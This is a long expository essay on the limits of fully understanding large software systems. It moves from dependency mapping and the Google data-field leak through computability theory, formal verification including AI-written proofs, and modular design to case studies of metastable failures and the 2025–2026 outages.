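A company can also find the connections between services by monitoring the system while it runs. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) describes a tool that monitors network activity from inside the operating system. In three minutes it found all 20 services in a test system and 32 connections between them, without reading any configuration. But the researchers had built the test system themselves and sent it requests at a steady rate, and they had no evidence about rarely used connections.

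Real systems have many rarely used services. At Alibaba, 21 percent of services received fewer than ten calls in two weeks. A random three-minute recording would have less than a 1 in 700 chance of including a call to any particular one of them. Longer recordings include more of these services, but they also have gaps. Meta records only a sample of requests and limits how much it keeps. In its records for a service that ranks items such as posts, 80 percent of the call paths that reached the third level broke off there, although most requests never went that deep. DOCC Lab, a research group at Tufts University, found that discarding inconsistent records from Alibaba's 2021 data left only 58.32 percent of the traced requests. Its reconstruction method raised that share to 83.82 percent, and to 98.6 percent for the 2022 data.

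Each method misses different things, so it makes sense to combine them. *The Dependency Black Hole* (2026) mapped a large industrial product using build records, observed connections, issue tickets and data on which teams owned and worked on each service. With enough work of this kind, a company could probably keep a nearly complete list of its code, services and libraries at a given moment. Undeclared uses of data would be the hardest part to get right. When someone finds a security flaw in a library, the company can use the list to look up which of its products contain that library.

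### The leaked list of Google's data fields

In 2024 Google accidentally published internal documentation for a system that stores information about web pages and other content. The documentation stayed in a public code repository from 27 March to 7 May. In *Secrets from the Algorithm*, King (2024) counted 14,014 attributes, or data fields, across 2,596 types of record. heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes* reports that Google confirmed the documents were genuine. In a statement to MediaPost, the company warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information".

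heise online describes the attributes as things Google uses to weight search results, but that goes too far. King notes that some of the records belong to YouTube, Google Books or an internal calendar, and that Google no longer uses some of the attributes. He still thought that most of them were ranking factors. That is hard to square with Pandu Nayak's testimony, which put the number of signals somewhere between a hundred and several hundred, unless a typical signal draws on dozens of fields.

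A typical entry gives little more than a name and a type. The entry for "siteAuthority" shows that it is a whole number and that Google uses it in Q*, its measure of page quality, but gives no formula for it. The click data include fields called "goodClicks" and "badClicks", but their entries don't explain what makes a click bad. Many descriptions refer readers to internal pages that only Google's staff can open.

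ProMarket compares the leak to a list of ingredients without the recipe. Kim said more precisely on his 2025 call that the documents name components of the ranking system but omit the details of their curves and thresholds. For example, on the S-shaped curve from the previous section, with a steepness of 1, a raw value of 6 becomes about 0.02 if the threshold is 10, but 0.98 if it is 2. A reader of the leak could therefore know a signal's name and its value for a page without knowing whether it helped that page.

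Unlike Google, which had an interest in playing down the leak, King had an interest in playing it up. He works in search engine optimisation, the business of getting websites to rank higher, and he accused Google's spokespeople of lying about what the company measures. Yet he too found no scoring functions, weights or source code in the leak.

The leaked names were also becoming outdated. The 2025 list of experiments includes many of them, along with new ones such as SuperGlue. The consultant who wrote Search Engine Land's article thinks SuperGlue may replace Glue, the counterpart of Navboost. He may be right, but the name alone isn't enough evidence to confirm it.

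Adding a formula to every entry would help a great deal with hand-crafted signals but less with learned components, because an input's effect there depends on the other inputs. Sculley and colleagues call this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle.

Suppose a model scores pages by multiplying two signals by learned weights and adding the results. It learns from two pages. The first has signal values of 1 and 0 and a correct score of 3, so the first weight must be 3. The second has values of 1 and 1 and a correct score of 5, so the second weight must be 2. Then another team fixes an error in the first signal, and the second page's values become 0 and 1. After retraining, the first weight is still 3, but the second rises from 2 to 5, even though nobody changed the second signal.

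The change also affects pages unrelated to the fix. A page with signal values of 2 and 0 scores 6 both before and after. A page with values of 0 and 2 goes from 4 to 10 and overtakes it. A complete inventory would list the same two signals and the same scoring program before and after the change. Something similar could happen when engineers refit a hand-crafted signal that combines several inputs to new data.

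## Describing every internal state

A complete list of a system's parts would still leave out what those parts hold at a given moment. One person could write down all 133 reachable states of the three-page search program from the first section, but nobody could do that for even one real server.

### How many states a memory has

A bit is a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible states, so a memory of n bits has 2ⁿ of them. Ten bits have 1,024 states. Three hundred bits, enough to store about 37 letters of text, have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

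A server with 64 gigabytes of memory has about 5.5 × 10¹¹ bits. The number of its possible states has 165 billion digits, so printing that number would take 55 million pages at 3,000 digits a page. This leaves out the server's disks and all the other servers in the system.

Listing all the states is impossible, but an engineer can easily copy any single state, which takes up 64 gigabytes, onto an ordinary disk.

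Most of the possible states never occur, though. Suppose the small search program keeps each of its three totals in 8 bits and each of its two query words in 3 bits, and uses 2 more bits to record how far it has got. That makes 32 bits, or 4,294,967,296 possible states, and the program can reach about one in 32 million of them. It can never give page 1 a total of 200, for example, because no two-word query produces a total that high.

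People can also describe states without listing them. A car odometer with six wheels has a million states, and anyone who knows how each wheel turns the next one knows them all. An odometer with 100 wheels would have more states than the observable universe has atoms, but it would be no harder to understand.

### What no program can decide

Some questions about programs have no general method of solution, and people sometimes take this to mean that nobody can fully understand software. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can answer this correctly in every case. The proof is short:

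1. Suppose that a program H could always give the right answer.
2. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H's answer is that D stops, D runs forever, and if the answer is that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

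Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it lists page 2 first for the query "black tea". To find out whether a program P stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then acts as the three-page search program. The new program lists page 2 first only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

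The two theorems rule out any single method that works for all programs, but they don't imply that any particular program is impossible to understand. For example, the trace in the first section proved that the three-page program lists page 2 first. A practical checking tool can also avoid the problem by sometimes returning "unknown."

Zenil, Schmidt and Tegnér (2015), in *Causality, Information and Biological Computation*, draw a stronger conclusion from Turing's result. They write that "only trivial programs can be fully understood analytically", and that testing is the only way to find out whether a machine will halt. That goes too far, since programmers have proved that some quite complicated programs always halt.

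Their example of rule 30 is more convincing. Rule 30 is a tiny program that works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a table with eight entries determines every cell's new colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, it produces a pattern that looks random. In 2015 nobody had found a significant shortcut, so anyone who wanted the thousandth row had to compute the rows before it.

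Even so, some facts about rule 30 can be worked out without running it. According to the table, a white cell with two white neighbours stays white, so the black cells can spread by at most one place per step in each direction. After 1,000 steps, every cell more than 1,000 places from the starting cell must still be white.

The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. If a machine has N possible states, takes no input and involves no chance, then within N steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. Running the machine for N steps therefore always shows whether it will ever stop. For a machine with 300 bits of memory that runs a billion steps a second, this could take 6 × 10⁷³ years.

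### Arguments that some systems must be incomprehensible

The computer scientist Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that no human can completely understand, even with a fully accurate explanation. He is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is "fully controllable, explainable and safe".

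A person can understand an odometer without having a separate thought for every reading. This is a problem for the argument that humans could never fully understand some possible minds because a human mind has finitely many states and those minds have far more. The argument relies on the pigeonhole principle, by which eleven pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only ten holes. The principle does imply that nobody can have a separate thought for every state of a large enough machine. But the argument would also make an odometer incomprehensible if it had enough wheels, so something must be wrong with it.

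His argument from compression is better. An explanation has to be shorter than the system it explains, or it is just a copy. There are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can shorten all eight and still tell them apart. The same is true at any length, so some systems have no shorter exact description.

Understanding a system may not require an exact description of everything it contains. Google's table of clicks probably can't be reduced to a formula, because it records what millions of people happened to do, but an engineer can understand how the table affects ranking without knowing its entries. The weights of a neural network are a harder case because they act as both the data and the procedure, even though they are fully visible.

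Yampolskiy describes a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. Listing all hundred facts and all the weights would be useless to most people, while listing only the top two would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. He concludes that the more accurate an explanation is, the less comprehensible it is. Google's hand-crafted signals are a partial counterexample. An engineer can start with a few top-level scores, which are exact, and look up the raw signals behind any one of them. This works because logarithms and sums can be separated into simple parts, which is usually not possible with a neural network's calculations.

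He also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof in a given formal system. If an explanation is a proof, some decisions might have no explanation. But the step-by-step record of a program's run proves that its code and data led to its decision, though there may be no proof that the decision was a good one.

Yampolskiy cites another theorem by the computer scientist Charlesworth, who asked whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence. According to the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem implies that no agent can satisfy "a rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge". The theorem limits what agents can deduce about themselves, so it doesn't obviously prevent engineers from understanding a separate system such as a search engine.

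I think Yampolskiy is right about the remaining practical point, that an explanation can be too long for anyone to survey. Many of the proofs that programmers now rely on are too long to survey.

### Proofs that cover every state

Programmers can prove things about all of a program's reachable states with an invariant, which is a statement that is true at the start and that every step keeps true. Suppose someone changes the small search program to accept queries of any length. An 8-bit total can't go above 255, and adding 1 to 255 takes it back to 0, which would ruin the ranking. To find out when this can happen, a programmer can use the invariant that no total is greater than 2k, where k is the number of words the program has looked up so far.

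- At the start, k is 0 and so are the totals.
- The largest number in the index is 2, so each lookup adds at most 2 to any total. It also raises k by 1, which raises the limit by 2. If the statement was true before the lookup, it is still true afterwards.

A 127-word query therefore can't produce a total above 254. There are about 5 × 10¹¹⁴ such queries, and the proof covers all of them without anyone having to run the program. The guarantee ends at 128 words, because if someone types "tea" 128 times, page 2's total reaches 256, which the program stores as 0. Page 2 then drops to last place, even though it mentions tea the most.

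The invariant allows some states that never occur, such as a total of 2 for every page after one word. This is harmless as long as the invariant includes every reachable state and rules out the error. The invariant also depends on the index, so if someone added a page that mentioned tea three times, the longest safe query would fall from 127 words to 85.

Model checking usually takes less thought than finding an invariant, because a program starts from the initial state, visits every reachable state and checks each one for the error. If it finds the error, it prints the steps that led to it. Checking the original search program would take only 133 visits. But two independent copies have 133 × 133 = 17,689 combined states, ten copies have 1.7 × 10²¹, and 38 copies have more than the universe has atoms. This growth is called state explosion. Model checkers can reduce it by using one formula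 to represent many states, but Alibaba had nearly 1.9 million running copies of its services.

Invariants have worked for at least one substantial piece of software in real use, a deliberately small kernel called seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code always follows a specification of what the kernel should do. They wrote an abstract specification, a more detailed one that includes the data structures, and the C code itself. They then proved that the detailed specification allows everything the code can do, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one allows.

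The proof needed over 150 invariants. One was that if an object in memory refers to a second object, the kernel can trace the reference back from the second to the first. The kernel uses this to remove every reference to an object when deleting it. Among other things, the proof shows that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it ends. Klein and colleagues say they can predict "precisely how the kernel will behave in every possible situation".

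The verification of the seL4 kernel comes very close to full mechanistic understanding of 8,700 lines of C. It took 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods. Designing and writing the kernel took only about 2.2 person-years. Before verification of the C code began in earnest, student projects that used the kernel and work on a version for another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The verification found another 144.

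At 11 person-years per 8,700 lines, proving Google's two billion lines of code correct would take about 2.5 million person-years. The real figure could be higher, because a change in one place can break invariants elsewhere. When the seL4 team added a new kind of single-use permission, they changed less than 5 percent of the code, but repairing the proof took about 17 percent of the original effort.

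The guarantee also had exceptions. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines as verified, because the proof left out 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumed that the assembly code, the compiler and the hardware were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The proof that secrets don't leak still doesn't cover timing leaks, in which a program infers a secret from how long something takes. The specification itself could also be wrong. Klein and colleagues admit that a cynic might say their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification.

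### Proofs written by AI

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (December 2025) argued that AI would make this kind of proof much cheaper. It wouldn't matter if a language model wrote nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker would reject any invalid proof and the model could try again.

Less than a year later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich at MIT used AI agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-style operating system. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes their proof, which starts from the compiled machine code instead of the C source.

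| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Time | about 20 person-years | 102 days |
| Processor cores | 1 | 8 |

One of the theorems is that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can reply only with "hello world" or one of a few error messages. The theorem holds for every order in which the eight cores might act, and the system keeps working correctly after a power failure at any moment. But the theorem only limits what the system may print, so a system that never printed anything would also satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 and see that it does respond.

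Other projects have covered more code but proved less about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are 180 million lines long, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at 239 entry points, for all inputs under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs. In November, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced over three million lines of proof for the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal.

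Proof checkers are programs too, and they can have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean, a widely used checker, had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a checker accept a false theorem. It recommends further tests for AI-written proofs.

It's less clear how much anyone understands as a result. The seL4 team worked out their invariants themselves, although the whole proof was too long for any of them to keep in their head. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the xv6 proof in detail, helped design its specifications, and gave the agents instructions three times as long as their paper. But they didn't have to read the 1.6 million lines. They know that the theorem is true and roughly why, but nobody knows the full derivation.

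A search engine raises a further difficulty because a proof requires a specification. Engineers could try to prove that a ranking program never crashes, or that it never returns a page on a list of removed pages, for any query and any index contents. But nobody has a formal definition of the most useful page, and Google pays people to judge usefulness. A specification of the exact order of results for every query would have to repeat the ranking formula in some form, and proving that the program followed it would not show that the order was good.

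### What engineers record

Engineers can look at the states that actually occur instead of every possible state. They can't record all of these either, so they record selected events. A program adds a line to a file called a log when something notable happens, such as an error. A trace follows one request through many services. The first service gives the request an identifier, and each service passes it to the next and reports when it started and finished. Another program combines the reports into a tree that shows which service called which and how long each call took.

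Tracing every request is expensive, so companies like Meta keep only a sample. Suppose a service handles ten million requests a day, one in a million triggers a certain fault, and engineers trace one request in a thousand. The fault occurs ten times a day, but on average they will trace it only once every 100 days. They could keep the trace of every request that ends in an error, but that won't help if the fault produces a wrong answer without an error.

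Logs and traces also miss many timing problems. Suppose two programs each add a click to a count of 10. If both read 10 before either writes, both write 11 and one click is lost. The logs show two successful updates, but the error came from the order of a few memory operations within a tiny fraction of a second. More detailed logging would slow the programs, which might prevent the error from occurring while engineers are looking for it.

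Hardware can fail silently too. A defective processor may return a wrong sum without reporting an error, and the log will then contain the wrong sum. A proof about the software can't prevent this, since it holds only if the hardware works.

Even the idea of the whole system's state at one moment is hard to apply, because the clocks on different servers disagree slightly and some messages are always in transit between them. A method that K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published in 1985 can assemble a consistent state from many machines, but it may be one that the system could have been in and never was.

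### A chip with every state on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, the neuroscientists Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how useful a nearly perfect record of a system's internal states would be. They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulation that gave the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

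Jonas and Kording ran the first ten seconds of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the chip as an animal's brain and the games as the animal's behaviour, and analysed the data with standard methods from neuroscience. Engineers already understand this chip at every level, from single transistors up to the arithmetic unit, so it was easy to judge whether the methods had revealed how it works.

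In one test, Jonas and Kording damaged the transistors one at a time, as neuroscientists do with parts of animal brains. They forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. The damage made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games in 1,560. It stopped two games in another 200 cases and only one in 186. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) A transistor whose damage stops only Donkey Kong is not necessarily specific to that game.

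No transistor is specific to one game. Transistors carry out simple operations that every game can use, such as adding two numbers. Suppose a damaged transistor makes an adder always carry a 1 out of the last binary digit. Then 3 + 5 still gives 8, because adding two odd numbers produces that carry anyway, but 2 + 4 also gives 8. A game that added only odd numbers while starting up would run normally, but another would fail, and the transistor would look as if it were specific to the game that failed.

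The other methods also found patterns, some of them similar to those in real brains.

| Method | What it found | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types, including one that stores data | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors with a strong link to brightness | The five examples shown had no direct role in setting brightness |
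| Looking for correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong ones across the group | Very simple interactions produced the same pattern as in brains |
| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that differed between regions | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | Some real influences between regions | In Pitfall it missed an influence that engineers know exists |
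| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | These revealed little about how the chip processes information |

Jonas and Kording largely agree with the obvious objection that they used the wrong methods. They had only simulated the start of three games, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data. They suggest that damaging transistors would have revealed more if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was running. Looking for parts within parts might have helped, and so might comparing several processors. A better hypothesis would have helped too, because if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have looked for one. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but wouldn't with the approaches used at the time.

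More data about the chip wouldn't have been enough. The simulation could already predict what every transistor would do next, but researchers still needed to know which groups of transistors form a unit and what each unit is for. Engineers who debug a search engine usually have that knowledge from the start, because other engineers designed and named most of the components.

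## How modules make large systems understandable, and how failures cross them

An engineer who knows that a group of transistors forms an adder can stop thinking about the transistors. People make sense of large systems by repeating this step. They study one component closely and treat the others as simple units.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) offered an explanation of why this works so often. He called a system complex if it has many parts whose interactions aren't simple, so that even someone who knows all the parts and the laws of their interaction can't easily infer what the whole will do. He argued that most such systems consist of subsystems that have subsystems of their own.

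### Watches, safes and warm rooms

Simon began with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, the watch Tempus is working on falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. That takes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies, and a phone call ruins only the assembly he is working on.

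Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus completes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call, and his chance of doing that on any attempt is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million. Hora's chance of completing an assembly is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. To get n parts in a row without a call, a watchmaker has to try to add

(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) / 0.01

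parts on average. This comes to 2.3 million for Tempus. For one of Hora's assemblies it is 10.6, so his whole watch takes about 1,170, and Tempus needs about 2,000 times as long. Simon's own answer was 4,000. His shortcut charged Hora for only five parts per attempt, although most of Hora's attempts run to all ten.

The parable is about building things, and Simon used it mainly to explain why evolution would favour systems made of stable subsystems. His example of a safe is closer to the problem of understanding a system. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. On average, a burglar guessing at random needs about fifty billion billion tries to open it, but only 500 if each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. An engineer who can test components one at a time has the same advantage.

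This works only if components don't affect each other too much. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its subsystems are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. He imagined a perfectly insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees, and the room next door has cubicles at 20 and 30. Within hours the first room settles at about 15 degrees and the second at about 25. After several days both are at 20. Anyone forecasting the second room's temperature over those days needs only the first room's average temperature, not the temperature of each of its cubicles.

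Simon conceded that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He thought such systems were still common in nature, but he left open the possibility that people mostly notice the systems they can understand.

### Hiding decisions behind an interface

Programmers can design their systems to be nearly decomposable because they choose how to divide them into modules. A module is a component that others use through a fixed interface without relying on how it works inside. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) proposed that each module should hide one design decision from all the rest.

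His example was a program that takes lines of text, moves words from the front of each line to the end, and lists all the resulting versions alphabetically. From "black coffee" and "green tea" it produces "black coffee", "coffee black", "green tea" and "tea green". The obvious way to divide the program is by steps, with separate modules for reading the text, shifting the words, sorting and printing. But then every module depends on how the text is laid out in memory, and a programmer who changes the layout has to change them all.

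In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text, and the others call it to get, say, the third character of the second word in line 5. Only that module depends on how the text is stored. Programmers call this information hiding.

Parnas pointed out that the two versions could be identical once translated into a running program. The modules exist in the source code that people read and change, so two engineers with different source code for the same running program could understand it to very different degrees. Parnas judged the second version easier to understand, but admitted that this was subjective.

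Suppose that the index of the three-page search program from the first section becomes a separate service. Its contract is that a caller sends a word and gets back three counts, one per page, or three zeros if the word isn't in the index. From the contract alone, an engineer who works on the scorer can still conclude that word order doesn't matter and that a misspelt word will never change the ranking. These conclusions hold whether the service looks the counts up in a table or recounts the words on every page each time, so the team that runs it could switch methods without telling anybody.

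This is how someone can do useful work on one of Meta's 18,500 services. If the service calls five others, its engineers need to read five contracts instead of the code of every service in the company.

### What a contract leaves out

The index service's contract specifies the answer but not how long it takes. Parnas left timing out on purpose. In his design, nobody who uses the sorting module can tell from the results whether it sorts the whole list in advance or finds each item on request. But a program that waits only half a second for a reply might succeed with one version and give up on the other.

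Services can also affect each other without any contract between them. At Alibaba, where the average machine ran 15 copies of services, one busy copy could take processor time from the other 14. Those 14 would still return correct answers, but more slowly.

Some users of a module also rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Suppose the index service happens to list pages in numerical order, and the sorter breaks ties by keeping the order of that list. Pages 1 and 3 tie for "black tea", so page 1 ranks above page 3. Years later the index team rearranges its table, and page 3 moves above page 1 in the results, even though the index team has kept to its contract and the sorter's code hasn't changed.

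Engineers can write some of this into a contract, such as a promise to answer within 100 milliseconds for up to ten requests a second. But the number of requests depends on the callers, and they may behave differently when answers are late.

### How retries keep a service overloaded

Messages get lost in any large network, so most programs send a request again if they don't get an answer in time. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows how these retries can keep a service from recovering. In the paper's example, a server handles 10 requests a second and queues up to 150 more. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer and then try again, up to five times.

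1. Normally 5 requests arrive each second, half of what the server can handle, and hardly any of them have to wait.
2. A surge raises the rate to 15 a second. The queue grows by 5 requests every second, so after ten seconds it holds 50, and a new request has to wait 5 seconds.
3. Clients start to time out and send their requests again. The server spends time on old requests whose senders have stopped waiting, while the retries lengthen the queue. It soon reaches its limit of 150, which means a wait of 15 seconds.
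4. After ten minutes the surge ends, and new requests fall back to 5 a second. But clients now send each one up to six times, so as many as 30 a second reach a server that can handle 10.
5. The queue therefore stays full. The server is working at full speed, but its answers come ten seconds too late, so the clients keep retrying.

In the simulation, the server was still stuck 30 minutes after the surge ended. With a queue limit of 35 instead of 150, it recovered.

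| | Limit of 150 | Limit of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait when the queue is full | 15 seconds | 3.5 seconds |
| Accepted requests answered within 5 seconds | almost none | almost all |
| After the surge | stays overloaded | recovers |

With the longer queue, the same program on the same hardware can handle 5 requests a second easily or fail at it indefinitely, depending on what happened earlier. The difference is in the internal state, meaning the queue and the retries that clients have yet to send, so there is no faulty line of code to find. If engineers blocked new requests for a minute, the retries would run out, the queue would empty, and the service would work again.

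This is a metastable failure, a term from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021). Isaacs and colleagues roughly define a system as metastable if it has separate groups of states and takes much longer on average to move from one group to another than to settle into one of them from anywhere else.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, call the faults underlying metastable failures "sins of composition". Each component responds to trouble in a way that would restore normal operation if it were alone, but its response disturbs the others. They argue that overload is only a symptom, since in one failure of this type, at a large gaming platform, the number of active servers kept rising and falling. For retries, they recommend that clients wait longer after each failed attempt or, better, that the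 server handle new requests before repeated ones.

Simon's building helps explain why such failures are hard to predict. While the wait is under 5 seconds, its length doesn't change how clients behave, so the queue and the clients interact only weakly. Above 5 seconds, the length of the queue determines how much the clients send, which in turn determines the length of the queue. A system can thus be nearly decomposable in normal operation but not under stress, when engineers most need to analyze it part by part.

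*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examined hundreds of public incident reports and found metastable failures at organisations of every size. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable, and retries sustained more than half of the failures in the study. The outages typically lasted four to ten hours.

Companies accept the risk because the safe alternative is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If a cache, a store of recent answers, answers 90 percent of requests, the company can serve 3,000 a second with the same database. But if the cache fails, the database gets ten times what it can handle. Besides caches and retries, Brooker (2021) mentions slow error handling and load balancing as possible triggers of a metastable failure, and considers even that list far from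 complete.

### Two outages in 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, programs across the internet lost contact with DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

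1. One Enactor made this check and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile a second Enactor applied a much newer plan everywhere and began to delete old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check had passed, but by now it was out of date.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old plan, and every address in the entry disappeared with it.

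An empty entry now blocked all later plans, and no Enactor could repair the system. Each rule was reasonable by itself. The flaw could appear only in the unlikely case that one Enactor fell several generations of plans behind and then wrote its old plan just as another was cleaning up.

The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the DNS entry as the source 50 minutes later and had restored it by 2:25 a.m. AWS doesn't say when they worked out the sequence that had emptied the entry, which must have been harder than finding that it was empty.

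By then a second problem had developed in EC2, which rents out virtual computers. An EC2 management program depends on DynamoDB to renew a lease with every physical server every few minutes, and leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". As in the retry example, the backlog sustained itself after the original fault was gone.

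Nobody had written a recovery procedure for this. After trying several other measures, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the program's machines at 4:14 a.m., and by 5:28 the program had all its leases again. Further backlogs followed. One system removed healthy machines from service because it was testing new ones before their network settings had arrived. The whole event lasted until 2:20 p.m., although DynamoDB had been down for less than three hours.

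A month later, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. The company carries traffic between websites and their visitors, and one of its learned components estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. That model requires a file listing its inputs, which a database query produces every five minutes. On 18 November, according to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions. The query asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it was in. It had always returned columns from one database, and whoever wrote it had assumed that it always would. After the change, it also returned columns from a second database.

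The file grew past a limit of 200 inputs, which was set so that the software could reserve memory in advance. On machines with the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software, the program crashed and visitors got error pages. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away many real people. Cloudflare's detailed account still leaves a small gap, because Cloudflare says the file usually had about 60 inputs and doubled, which would make only about 120.

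The engineers took about two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. An automated test had detected the problem within minutes, but the symptoms led the team to suspect an attack. The new permissions had reached only part of the database, so each run of the query could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the whole network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down by coincidence.

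Other connections that no contract described made the failure worse. Tools that collect details about errors used so much processor time that they slowed the pages still working. After engineers installed a good file at 14:30, so many people kept trying to log in to Cloudflare's control panel that it was unreliable for another hour.

### The outages of November 2026

A year later, several large organisations had outages within a week. An Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), gives the explanations available so far.

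| Date | Organisation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A failed server upgrade and a "latent defect" in a network fix from the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
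| 17 November | National Security Agency | Systems that did not restart after security patches |

The government and the companies said they had no evidence that these outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Someone did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident. The closest thing to a common factor is the rush to patch flaws that AI tools have found in widely used software. The director of national intelligence blamed such patches for the agency's outage, while Microsoft said AI had not caused its own. Failures that happen close together don't always share a mechanism, though they can seem to, as they did to Cloudflare's engineers when their status page went down.

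### Explaining a failure and predicting one

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a nuclear power plant, for example, small faults can combine in ways nobody planned for, and the parts are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is organised, even if they are rare. He also warned that adding safety devices creates more interactions. In the DynamoDB outage, for example, the old plan could overwrite the new one only because Amazon ran several Enactors for reliability.

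In *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011), Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues make a similar argument about software. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost some $800 billion in value in about ten minutes and soon recovered most of it. Investigators took five months to conclude that one hurried sale of futures contracts had set off a chain of reactions among automated trading programs. Sommerville and colleagues attribute the crash to interactions between the programs rather than bugs in any of them. They write that the behaviour of such a collection is "impossible to completely predict".

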